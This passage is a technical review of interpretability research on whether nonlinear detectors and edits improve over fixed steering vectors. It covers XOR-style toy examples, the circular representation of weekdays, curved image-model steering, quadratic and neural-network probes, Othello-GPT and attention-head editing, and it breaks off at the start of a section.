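In the XOR problem, with clusters at (±1, ±1), the score x₁x₂ has gradient (x₂, x₁). Adding a vector of length α along (1,0) changes the score by exactly αx₂. However small α is, this raises the score at (1,1) and (−1,1) and lowers it at (1,−1) and (−1,−1). The vector fails to raise the score at all four clusters because the slope along (1,0) has a different sign at different clusters. Overshooting isn't the cause, since the score has no curvature in this direction.

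With α = 2, the push moves (−1,1) onto (1,1), which adds the concept as intended, but it also moves (−1,−1) onto (1,−1), which removes the concept. No single vector can move both clusters that lack the concept onto clusters that have it, because (1,−1) would have to move by (0,2) or (−2,0), while (−1,1) would have to move by (0,−2) or (2,0).

A push of length 2 along (1,1)/√2 makes all four scores positive. The last column of the table gives the scores of a second detector, which adds a Gaussian bump of width 0.5 at each cluster with the concept and subtracts one at each cluster without it. Before the push, this detector also classifies every cluster correctly, with scores of about 1 and −1.

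| Original cluster | Concept | Position after the push | x₁·x₂ after the push | Bump detector after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | present | (2.41, 2.41) | 5.83 | 0.0003 |
| (−1,−1) | present | (0.41, 0.41) | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| (1,−1) | absent | (2.41, 0.41) | 1.00 | 0.009 |
| (−1,1) | absent | (0.41, 2.41) | 1.00 | 0.009 |

At the two clusters without the concept, the slope along this push is zero, so the whole rise comes from the curvature term. Every point ends up between 0.83 and 2 away from the nearest original cluster. The two detectors agreed on the original data but give very different scores on the pushed points, so the size of the effect depends on how a detector extrapolates.

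The push also lowers the AUROC of x₁·x₂ from 1 to 0.5, because one cluster with the concept now scores above both clusters without it and the other scores below them. This drop can't happen with a linear detector. A refitted quadratic detector still separates the classes perfectly. Unlike a fixed vector, an edit that computes the gradient at each activation can push the clusters in different directions.

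### Days of the week

Real models have concepts that no single direction captures. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. They call such a feature linear because it lies in a low-dimensional subspace, here a plane, but it isn't one-dimensional.

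They also tested whether models use the circle by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 correctly, and Mistral answered 31. They then moved the day's activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried other points in the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

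Suppose the circle has radius 1 and we want to move every day forward by one. Each day has to move 0.87 in a different direction, and the seven displacements add up to zero. The difference in means is therefore zero, and so is the best single vector in the least-squares sense. A rotation by a seventh of a turn, which is an affine edit, moves every day correctly.

Turning every day into Thursday is easier. A push towards Thursday brings every day's angle closer to Thursday's than to any other day's once the push is longer than 2.25, about 1.9 times the distance between Thursday's position and the average of the other days. A push of that length moves Thursday itself to a radius of 3.25, but Engels and colleagues tested radii only up to 2.

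More recent work suggests that the circle is really seven separate states. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and steered along it in equal steps at layer 2. The output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. A small push away from a day may therefore do almost nothing, while a slightly larger one changes the day. The response was smoother at layer 28, close to the output. This helps explain why *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), which steered at a late layer, found gradual changes. Part of the uneven pattern comes from the output scores of the weekday names, but some of it remained after Gupta and colleagues excluded those words.

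Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that the circle of days also encodes the time of day. Gupta and colleagues also found a shift, but of at most 6.3 degrees for explicit clock times, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally long push outside the circle's plane made it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so an added vector can change the hour even though the days form a circle.

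A fixed added vector may also change one particular day into another. Gupta and colleagues placed all seven days after the same text and found that changing the text mostly shifted the seven positions together. Removing this common shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. The displacement from Monday to Tuesday is therefore similar in many contexts, but it differs from the displacement from Thursday to Friday.

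### A concept that is hard to read but easy to edit

A concept can also require a nonlinear detector even when simple addition is enough to edit it. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols and then repeat them. These networks read one symbol at a time and store everything in one vector. In the smallest networks, whose vectors had 48 or 64 numbers, each symbol had its own direction, and the size of its contribution encoded its place in the sequence.

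Decimal numbers work similarly. To change the second digit of 3.47 from 4 to 8, we add 0.4, whatever the first digit is. But no linear function of the number gives the second digit, because reading it requires finding and subtracting the first.

In the networks of size 64, linear and MLP probes failed to read the whole sequence at once, but a probe that removed the symbols one by one was almost perfect. The researchers learned a vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. To replace a symbol, they added the new symbol's vector minus the old one's, multiplied by the scale for that position. The network then repeated the altered sequence correctly 87% of the time, compared with 1% or less when they swapped linear subspaces. Without the learned scaling, accuracy was 21%.

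If we know the old symbol and its position, we can make this edit by adding a vector, but that vector isn't the same for every activation. Larger networks stored positions in separate linear subspaces, and swapping those subspaces worked perfectly in networks of size 1,024. Csordás and colleagues leave open whether large transformers ever store anything by magnitude.

### Curved paths in image models

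The model may never use the points between two days of the week. Many visual concepts do have intermediate states, which researchers can prompt an image generator to produce. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) used the image model FLUX.1 to generate five ordered stages of each concept from the same initial noise, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They recorded what one block of the network added to the activations and drew a straight line from the average for the first stage to the average for the last.

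The middle stages were far from this line. Every middle stage scored above 0.4, and most scored above 0.7, on a scale where 0 means the stage lies on the line and 1 means its displacement from the first stage is perpendicular to the line.

Their method, KANSteer, learns a curve γ through the stages and a function that gives each activation a position z on it. The edit is

h′ = h + γ(z + α) − γ(z)

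If the curve is a straight line, γ(z) = c + zw, the displacement for every activation is αw, an ordinary steering vector. If γ is curved, the displacement depends on z.

As the straight edit got stronger, hair stayed straight and then suddenly curled, while the curved edit made it wavy first. The table gives averages over all concepts in the fastest version of FLUX.1. The first measure compares the change in the image with the change in the description. The second is the distance between the steered images, as a group, and images generated from prompts.

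| Measure | Straight edit | Curved edit |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the intended change (higher is better) | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| Distance from prompted images (lower is better) | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| Share of the activation change left unexplained | 62% | 47% |

When Butt and colleagues fitted both edits to the first three stages only and steered through all five, the curved edit still did better, but it leaves almost half of the change in the activations unexplained. Bending may not be the only reason the curved edit does better. Human age lies close to a straight line, yet at its middle stage, in another version of FLUX.1, the curved edit followed the intended change better and altered the image much less. A learned curve can also adapt the step size to the starting point, which would help even on a straight path.

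*Curveball Steering* (2026) uses synthetic data to isolate the effect of curvature. Adding a fixed vector moved points further off the data's curved surface as the curvature or steering strength increased. Above a certain curvature, this method failed badly, while a curved edit remained stable.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering vectors for behaviours in language models often work on average but fail on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this on 40 datasets of questions with two answers, one of which shows the behaviour. They computed the difference in means at the answer token, in layer 13 of Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 of Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and added it to the last token of new questions at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. For each question, they fitted a line across these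 strengths to the difference in logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) between the answer showing the behaviour and the other answer.

A negative slope means that the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on that question. Every dataset had such questions, and in several they made up almost half. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77), so the problem isn't specific to one model.

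*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 such datasets in the same Llama model, using 250 questions to compute each vector and 500 to test it. At strength 1, steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. Seven ways of writing the training prompts all produced vectors with a positive average effect, and none was clearly best. But the cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07, which is almost perpendicular, to 0.86.

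Two properties of a dataset's training activations predicted how well steering would work. Each training question gives a difference between the activations for its two answers, and steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the two classes were further apart along the difference in means, relative to their spread.

In contrast, *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found almost no correlation (−0.045) between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. But it measured separation as the raw gap between positive and negative examples, without dividing by the spread, and scored free text instead of answer choices, so the results don't directly conflict.

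### Does curvature explain the failures?

The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) concludes that steering vectors are unreliable because a fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that models often represent nonlinearly. This explanation fits the data, but so do others.

Curvature could cause failures in two ways. The vector could point the right way at an activation but overshoot, or the slope could differ in sign between activations, as in the four clusters. The results of Tan and colleagues are evidence against overshooting. Their steering strengths α are symmetric around zero, so a term in α² doesn't affect the fitted slope. Unless higher-order terms are large, a negative slope means that the vector already pointed the wrong way at that input. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) also suggests that overshooting matters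 little within a single step of text generation. Removing the most strongly curved directions from a steering vector cut the bound on the curvature along it by a factor of 1.7 to 12, but measurements on individual tokens barely changed. The vector itself also barely changed, and its cosine with the original stayed above 0.974.

Bas and Novak saw the behaviour become more pronounced and then less so as they increased the strength of the added vector. This looks like overshooting, but the text also became steadily less coherent over the same range, so the model may have stopped producing text in which a judge could recognise the behaviour.

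A difference in the sign of the slope doesn't prove that the model encodes the behaviour nonlinearly. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference in favour of the behaviour by c on every question, but also favours "Yes" over "No" by b. The measured effect is c + b when "Yes" shows the behaviour and c − b when "No" does. If b is larger than c, the vector shifts answers away from the behaviour on half of a balanced dataset. This is the four-cluster pattern again, with the model's preference for "Yes" as one coordinate and the meaning of "Yes" as the other. The product of these coordinates comes from how researchers score the answers, and the model could represent both the behaviour and the word "Yes" linearly.

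Tan and colleagues found biases of this kind. Even though they had balanced the training data, models were easier to steer towards "Yes" or "No", or towards option A or B, depending on the dataset. These biases explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others.

Low agreement among activation differences is also ambiguous. In the four clusters, adding the concept means moving from (1,−1) to (1,1) or from (−1,1) to (−1,−1). These displacements are opposite, so agreement is low because of the nonlinearity. But noise can also lower agreement. If every difference is the same vector δ plus random noise perpendicular to it and three times as long, the average cosine with δ is only 0.32, although δ may work equally well on every input.

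Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, come closer to separating the two. For each of 20 concepts, they applied five pairs of contrasting prompts to 100 questions. They divided the agreement among the resulting differences within the same question by the agreement among all differences. Noise in individual examples lowers both numbers, but a direction that rotates from question to question lowers mainly the second. Concepts with more rotation had lower best steering scores. The correlation across three models was −0.46, which accounts for about a fifth of the variance.

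Robertson and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difficulty to finding a good layer and strength, since a vector that fails at a standard setting may work at another. Braun and colleagues used one layer for all behaviours. So did Tan and colleagues, although they found that the best layer varied little between their datasets.

Steering may also fail because the model doesn't represent the concept at all for some inputs. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives this explanation for its most common type of failure, in which the activation projected negatively onto the steering direction (30–90% of failed prompts). But a concept with clusters on opposite sides, like the one at (1,1) and (−1,−1), could produce the same negative projections. Another 10–27% of failures occurred where the network was highly sensitive to small disturbances.

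Braun's thesis tested only added vectors, so it can't show that a more flexible edit would have worked on the inputs where they failed. A direct test would apply a curved edit to the same questions, while keeping side effects equal, and count how many now move the right way. It would also need a control edit that can vary its strength just as freely, but only along one direction, because otherwise an improvement could come from better-chosen strengths.

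## What is guaranteed when the edit is computed from the detector?

Computing an edit from the detector can guarantee a change in the detector's score, but not in the text the model produces. How much it guarantees depends on the detector's class. With a linear detector, we can set the score to any value. With a quadratic one, a small enough step along the gradient raises the score almost everywhere, but may never raise it above the threshold. With a neural network, the safe step size varies from one activation to the next and is usually unknown.

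### The smallest edit to a linear score

Suppose a linear probe gives an activation the score w·h + b, and we want the score to be at least t. If it already is, we leave the activation alone. Otherwise the edit θ has to make up the shortfall s = t − w·h − b, so w·θ = s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·θ is at most |w||θ|, so the edit must have a length of at least s/|w|. Only one edit is that short:

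θ = s·w / |w|²

Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, use this edit to keep a probe's output within a chosen range. They train a probe at each layer of a language model to predict how toxic or negative a text is, or whether it is in English or Spanish. If the probe's output for an activation is already in the range, they leave the activation unchanged. Otherwise, they move it to the nearest point where the output is in the range. The probe may apply a sigmoid or any other strictly increasing function to its linear score, because a limit on the output is then also a limit on the score.

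Every activation moves along the same line, as with a steering vector, but the distance depends on the activation. The guarantee is exact and requires no assumptions about the data, so it would hold even for a probe with random weights.

If the range shrinks to a single value, the edit becomes affine and gives every activation the same score. This makes the old probe useless, but it doesn't erase the concept. In the earlier example with correlated noise, deleting the probe's direction left the class means 0.67 apart.

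The edit is the smallest possible only when each layer is considered on its own. An edit at one layer changes the activations at all later layers, so finding the smallest set of edits for the whole network is much harder. That problem has no closed-form solution, so Cheng and Amo Alonso solve each layer separately.

### From the score to the text

In tests on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B, the probes' outputs landed in the chosen range, as the edit guarantees. Lower targets made the generated text less toxic, less negative or less English, but its scores from separate classifiers didn't match the targets. The edit could move language over the full range, sentiment over less of it, and toxicity over the least. Even the most extreme targets didn't remove all of the toxicity or negativity.

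The number of edited layers mattered a lot. When Cheng and Amo Alonso steered from English to Spanish at only the first, middle or last layer, each edit satisfied its own probe, but the text's average probability of being Spanish was 0.40 to 0.78, depending on the model and layer. Editing every layer from the eighth onwards raised this to between 0.92 and 0.99.

Unfamiliar prompts were another problem. On computer code, the probability of Spanish stayed at 0.89 in Llama and 0.93 in Mistral, but in Gemma it fell from 0.91 on familiar text to 0.29. On unfamiliar prompts, Gemma often wrote in other Romance languages, such as French or Portuguese. Its probes were trained only to distinguish English from Spanish, so they may well classify activations that lead to French as Spanish.

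Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that the guarantee would extend to the text if, at every possible activation, the probe's output equalled the score of the text that follows. If the two instead differ by at most ε on the edited activations, the text's score is within ε of the range. But researchers normally measure a probe's error on unedited activations. The proof also treats the text as a function of one activation, whereas the experiments generated up to 100 tokens.

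Another option is to take only the direction from the probe and learn from text how far to move the activation, as in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026). The strength is again an affine function of the activation, but they train it to make example completions more likely, using only ten examples per task. Averaged over 11 tasks, this beat a fixed strength for all three kinds of probe and all four models. An existing method that sets the strength with a logistic probe did no better than a fixed strength, and sometimes worse. Hsu and colleagues attribute this partly to its use of a single multiplier for all layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the strength comes from.

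### Quadratic probes and affine edits

A quadratic probe has the score

f(h) = h·Ah + w·h + b

where A is a symmetric matrix. Its gradient, 2Ah + w, gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, and this direction changes with h. A gradient step of size α is

h′ = h + α(2Ah + w) = (I + 2αA)h + αw

This edit is affine, and it stays affine if we repeat it any fixed number of times. Zhu and Khalili's method, WAQS, uses a single step of this kind.

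They also prove that, among detectors with continuous second derivatives, only linear and quadratic ones have affine gradient steps. If a gradient step is affine, subtracting h and dividing by α leaves an affine gradient. The second derivatives are therefore constant, so the score is a polynomial of degree at most two. A more complicated smooth detector needs a new gradient computation for every token.

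The theorem covers gradient steps, not affine edits in general. A gradient step on a quadratic score always has a symmetric matrix. The matrix in LEACE usually isn't symmetric, so LEACE is usually not a gradient step on any score. But the edit in *LiSeCo* with a single target value is a gradient step on the negative squared distance from the target, suitably scaled.

Folding the edit into the weights is exact only next to a weight matrix, such as at the output of a linear layer. In the residual stream, part of the activation comes from earlier layers without passing through any matrix, so the edit generally has to run at every token. Zhu and Khalili restrict the rank of the matrix A because a full one would have about 17 million entries in a model with 4,096 dimensions. In the simplest case, the quadratic part is a product of two linear scores, (u·h)(v·h), such as x₁·x₂.

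If both classes are Gaussian, with means μ₊ and μ₋ and covariances Σ₊ and Σ₋, the best possible detector is quadratic. Its gradient is

Σ₊⁻¹(μ₊ − h) − Σ₋⁻¹(μ₋ − h)

The first term pulls the activation towards the centre of the class with the concept, and the second pushes it away from the centre of the other class. Each term gives more weight to directions in which its class varies little. If the covariances are equal, the terms in h cancel and leave the Fisher discriminant, a constant vector.

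Following the gradient makes an activation more typical of one class relative to the other, but the activation can still end up very unusual for both.

### Stuck at the saddle

How far does one step raise a quadratic score? Write g for the gradient at h. Then

f(h + αg) − f(h) = α|g|² + α² g·Ag

If the lowest eigenvalue of A is −m, the right-hand side is at least α|g|²(1 − αm). Any α between 0 and 1/m therefore raises the score at every activation where the gradient isn't zero. For x₁·x₂, m is ½, so any positive α below 2 works. No small fixed vector raises the score on all four clusters.

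But a higher score may still be on the wrong side of the threshold. At (−1,1), the gradient of x₁·x₂ is (1,−1), which points at the origin. A step of size α leads to

(1 − α)·(−1,1), with score −(1 − α)²

This score is never positive. A step with α = 1 ends at the origin, a saddle point where the gradient is zero. A larger step continues past it towards (1,−1), the other cluster without the concept. The edit fails even though the detector classifies all four clusters perfectly and the edit follows its exact gradient. The gradient also doesn't give the shortest route to the boundary. The nearest points with a score of zero, (0,1) and (−1,0), are at a distance of 1, while the origin is 1.41 away.

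Small repeated steps from (−1,1) approach the origin and never leave the line. From a point slightly off the line, they eventually succeed. Starting at (−0.99,1) with α = 0.1, the score becomes positive after 27 steps, at about (0.01,0.12), which is far from every cluster. It takes 56 steps to get close to (1,1). Starting at (−1.01,1), the same procedure leads to (−1,−1) instead.

Real activations are scattered, so few lie exactly on such a line. If each cluster has Gaussian scatter with standard deviation 0.5, one step with α = 0.5 increases the share of positive scores in the cluster around (−1,1) from about 4% to about 37%. With α = 1, every activation moves to (x₁ + x₂, x₁ + x₂), whose score is a square and so can't be negative. The old detector therefore classifies every edited activation as having the concept. But a refitted quadratic detector can still separate most of the activations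 that lacked the concept, now centred on the origin, from those that had it, now centred on (2,2) and (−2,−2).

The trap also depends on scale. If the clusters were at (±1,±3), the gradient at (−1,3) would be (3,−1), and a single step with any α between ⅓ and 3 would give a positive score. With α = ⅔, the step would end at (1,2.33), fairly close to the cluster at (1,3).

### Gains over constant vectors

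Zhu and Khalili tested WAQS on TruthfulQA by editing a single attention head. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The table shows the percentage of true answers, and that percentage multiplied by the share of informative answers, which penalises evasive replies.

| Edit | True, Llama-2-7B | True × informative, Llama-2-7B | True, Gemma-3-12B | True × informative, Gemma-3-12B |
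|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic probe | 41.6 | 20.4 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Difference in means | 39.5 | 18.8 | 37.2 | 16.4 |
| Linear probe | 38.1 | 13.3 | 36.7 | 16.0 |

These gains are modest, and the comparison didn't hold side effects equal. In Llama, the quadratic edit raised the prediction loss on unrelated text to 2.41, compared with 2.17 for the difference in means and 2.13 for the linear probe.

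Zhu and Khalili also ran a test on Llama in which they averaged the quadratic probe's gradient over the training activations and added the average as a fixed vector. The combined measure dropped from 20.4 to 13.5, about the same as for the linear probe. The quadratic probe therefore did more than find a better constant direction. But this test removes variation in both direction and strength, so it doesn't show which kind of variation helped.

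On sycophancy, WAQS changed the model's preference between two answers by −0.078 when suppressing the behaviour and +0.032 when encouraging it. A linear probe changed it by −0.036 and +0.005. On corrigibility, the methods performed about the same. When Llama-2-7B was steered towards refusing harmful requests, WAQS allowed slightly fewer successful attacks than the constant vectors, or the same number, for each of the three attack methods. Spherical steering, an earlier nonlinear method, blocked one of the attacks completely, but the model did worse at arithmetic with it.

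### Multilayer networks

K-Steering uses a neural network as the detector. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) train one network with two hidden layers to recognise several styles at once, with a separate logit for each. To steer, they move the activations along the gradient that raises the average logit of the wanted styles and lowers that of the unwanted ones. They can take one step, or several of decreasing size, recomputing the gradient each time.

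The hidden layers use ReLU units, so they divide the activation space into regions where every logit is linear. For a single token, the first step adds the same vector anywhere in a region and a different vector in the next region. The logits are guaranteed to change as intended only until the activation crosses into another region.

The tests covered six conversational tones and ten debating styles, in up to three language models. For each method, GPT-4o-mini helped to find the greatest steering strength that kept the text coherent. A separate classifier then measured the wanted styles in the model's final layer. With one wanted style, a single step of K-Steering raised its probability by 0.17 to 0.56, while a form of the difference in means raised it by 0.02 to 0.43. With three wanted styles, the gains were only 0.07 to 0.09 for K-Steering and 0.00 to 0.08 for the difference in means. Compared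 with this method and a third, K-Steering did best in 13 of 15 settings, tied in one and lost in one.

Oozeer and colleagues gave the classifier the same design as the networks that supplied the edits but trained it on different data. They also had a language model judge the text in each setting, using the combination of styles for which the classifier measured the largest gap between K-Steering and the difference in means. The judge agreed with the classifier in 10 of 15 cases and preferred the difference in means in the other five. A fair coin would agree at least that often about 15% of the time. For single debating styles in Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier gave K-Steering an average gain of 0.56 and the difference in means 0.02. On the style with the largest gap, the judge scored K-Steering at 0.37 and the difference in means at 0.38.

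When both methods edited all layers, neither clearly outperformed the other. On six random pairs of debating styles, each method won two and they tied on the other two. Repeating small steps helped up to the ten steps tested, while large steps soon made the text incoherent.

K-Steering also has a version for removing a style, which reverses the activation's component along the gradient. On the four clusters, this would move (1,1) to (−1,−1), where the concept is still present and the score is unchanged. In practice, this version beat deleting the difference in means on six of the ten debating styles but on none of the six tones.

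### Othello: was the nonlinear detector necessary?

The board game Othello provides a cleaner test, because the rules determine what the model should do after an edit. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of legal moves without ever seeing a board. They then fitted probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while the best MLP probe was wrong 1.7% of the time.

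To change a disc from black to white, Li and colleagues took gradient steps on the activation until the MLP probe's output matched the new board. They edited the activation at the last move in five successive layers. Editing a single layer might not have been enough. In one example, the sixth layer changed the disc back after a successful edit at the fifth, and further edits at later layers made the change last.

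The errors for each position were the illegal moves among the model's top N moves plus the legal moves missing from them, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on boards that can't occur in a real game, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The edit therefore changed something the model used, and making that edit seemed to require a nonlinear detector.

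Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the almost perfect linear probes described earlier, which label each disc as "mine" or "yours" for the player to move. They added the probe's direction for the wanted state at every layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. When they erased a disc instead of flipping it, their method left 0.02 errors and the gradient method left 0.11.

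As with the four clusters, colour depends on two coordinates, here the disc's owner and the player to move. The vector needed to turn a black disc white depends on whose turn it is, so no single vector works for every black disc. But one vector can turn "yours" into "mine", so switching to those labels was enough to make both the detector and the edit linear.

The gradient method could have run into the saddle. At (−1,1), the gradient changes the owner and the turn by equal amounts, and changing both leaves the colour the same. It worked, possibly because the model represents the turn more strongly than the owner of a single disc, since the turn affects every disc on the board. The gradient would then mostly change the owner, as with the clusters at (±1,±3).

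### Separate probes as judges

Canby and colleagues used the validation probes described earlier to compare linear and gradient-based edits. BERT had to choose between verb forms such as "lock" and "locks" in sentences like "the boy with the keys … the door". The edits were meant to change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without affecting that of the other noun ("keys").

Completeness measures whether an edit changes what it should. For an edit that turns singular into plural, or the reverse, it is the average probability that a validation probe assigns to the new value. For an edit that removes grammatical number, it measures how close the probe comes to a 50:50 guess. Selectivity measures how little another probe's prediction for the second noun changes. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

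| Edit at the final layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear, sets a new value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (gradient, one step) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack (several attacks combined) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD (gradient, repeated steps) | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP (linear, removes the value) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE (linear, removes the value) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

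AlterRep moves each activation to the wanted side of a series of linear probes. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier fail. Here they act on an MLP probe, with a limit on how much each coordinate of the activation may change. At the final layer, they did much more damage to the second noun than the linear edits did. All three were more reliable than AlterRep at layers 1 to 9 but less reliable at layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers.

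The low completeness of INLP and R-LACE may be partly an artefact of the validation probes. AlterRep and INLP use the same linear probes, yet AlterRep scored 1.00 and INLP 0.33. Ordinary sentences have either a singular or a plural subject, so the validation probes were never trained on activations with number removed, and nothing in their training would make them output 50:50 on such activations.

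Canby and colleagues tested the model's answers only at the final layer, where the more reliable edits mostly had larger effects on those answers. The gradient edits could disrupt the answers as much as AlterRep, but only at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where selectivity was even lower. Davies and Khakzar (2024) warn about this kind of result in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, because a more flexible edit makes it harder to tell whether behaviour changed because of the intended property or because of damage to others.

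### Edits that fool only the detector

An edit can also produce the intended detector output without changing the part of the activation that the model uses. Suppose the later layers read a concept from the first coordinate of an activation, which has class means of −1 and 1 and a variance of 1 within each class. The second coordinate also encodes the concept, but the later layers don't use it. Its class means are −0.1 and 0.1, and its variance within each class is only 0.001. The noise in the two coordinates is independent.

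The difference in means is δ = (2, 0.2), and the Fisher discriminant is w = (2, 200). Almost all of the probe's weight is on the faint copy, and rightly so, because the copy is the better evidence. To give an average example without the concept the score of an average example with it, we have to raise the score by w·δ = 44. The smallest edit that does this is

44w / |w|² = (0.0022, 0.22)

The edit moves the detector's score across the whole gap between the classes, but it moves the coordinate that the model uses by about a thousandth of its gap. Minimising the edit's length favours the directions to which the detector is most sensitive, whether or not the model is sensitive to them.

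We can avoid this here by measuring length relative to the spread within each class, so that 0.22 in the second coordinate counts as a large change. With Σ as the within-class covariance, we then minimise θ·Σ⁻¹θ instead of |θ|², and the smallest edit that raises the score by s is

θ = s·Σw / (w·Σw)

For the Fisher discriminant, Σw equals δ, the difference between the class means. In the example, the edit is (2, 0.2), which moves both coordinates from one class mean to the other. LEACE also measures with the Fisher discriminant and moves along the difference in means. Even this edit works only if the later layers respond to the normal difference between the classes.

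A second probe wouldn't necessarily detect the problem. After the smallest edit, the average example is at (−0.998, 0.12). A probe that read only the first coordinate would still classify the concept as absent, but it would be just 84% accurate on unedited data, compared with 99.9% for a probe on the faint copy. Canby and colleagues pick the validation probe with the highest accuracy on unedited data, which is normally sensible, but here it would select a probe that wrongly indicates the edit worked. The model's output would reveal the failure because it would hardly change.

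## What does success show when the edit is more flexible than the probe?

A successful edit shows that changes at the edited place can influence the model's output. It doesn't show that the model represents the concept there, and it is weaker evidence of this when the edit is more flexible. A simple edit may work only where a linear probe has found the concept, but a trained edit that adapts to its input often works just as well at randomly chosen places. Researchers using an unrestricted nonlinear map can even make a network with random weights appear to carry out an algorithm that it can't perform.

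The strength of the evidence from a successful edit depends on how often the same kind of edit succeeds where the concept is absent. If it succeeds half the time in such places, a success at the chosen place can at most double the odds that the concept is there, even if the edit always succeeds where the concept is present.

### Choosing attention heads with linear probes

*Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI), introduced earlier, edits selected attention heads to make a language model more truthful. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, repeated this on Alpaca-7B, an early chat model with 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total. Each head outputs 128 numbers per token. The procedure has four steps:

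1. Join each TruthfulQA question to a true or false answer, add an unrelated question, and save every head's output at the last token.
2. Train a logistic probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and keep the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
3. For each of these heads, compute the direction u of the difference in means, and the standard deviation σ of the head's output along u.
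4. While the model writes its answer, add ασu to the head's output at every token, with the same strength α for all heads.

Two fine-tuned GPT models judge whether the answers are true and whether they are informative, and the main score is the product of the two averages.

ITI found that shifting a few selected heads made answers more truthful, and that shifting all the heads was no better. This suggests that truthfulness is located in the selected heads. As a control, Wang and Veitch applied the same procedure to 16 random sets of 16 heads. The probe-selected heads scored much higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

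The probe and the edit use the same activations. If true and false answers have nearly the same average in some head, the linear probe does badly there, and the edit direction u is mostly sampling noise. The edit then pushes the head's activations in an almost random direction, so its failure doesn't show what a better edit could do there.

### An edit trained on the output

Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at a given set of heads by training it on pairs of true and false answers to the same question. They used IPO, a method for training models on preferences. It raises the edited model's log-odds of the true answer over the false one, relative to the original model, until the increase reaches a target.

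The edit is a rank-one update to the matrix W that carries the heads' outputs into the residual stream. Let o be the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer, joined into one vector of 4,096 numbers, and let θ contain σu for each selected head and zeros elsewhere. The two edits are then

mean shift: W(o + αθ) = Wo + αWθ

rank-one edit: W(o + (a·o)b) = Wo + (a·o)Wb

The mean shift and the rank-one edit each push the residual stream along a fixed direction, Wθ for the mean shift and Wb for the rank-one edit. The mean shift always has strength α, whereas the rank-one edit has strength a·o, which depends on the activation and can be negative. If a·o were the same for every activation, the rank-one edit would just add a fixed vector.

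Training sets both a and b. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch force b to be zero at all the others. They don't restrict a, so even an edit to a single head can use the outputs of the whole layer to set its strength. A single-head edit has 128 adjustable numbers in b for its direction and 4,096 in a for its strength.

An edit of this form can work where a linear probe finds nothing, as in the XOR problem with clusters at (±1, ±1). Take a = (1,0) and b = (0,2), so that the edit adds 2x₁ to the second coordinate. The score x₁x₂ becomes

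x₁(x₂ + 2x₁) = x₁x₂ + 2x₁² = x₁x₂ + 2

because x₁² is 1 at every cluster. The edit raises all four scores by 2 and moves both clusters without the concept exactly onto clusters with it, which no single added vector can do.

### Random heads often do as well

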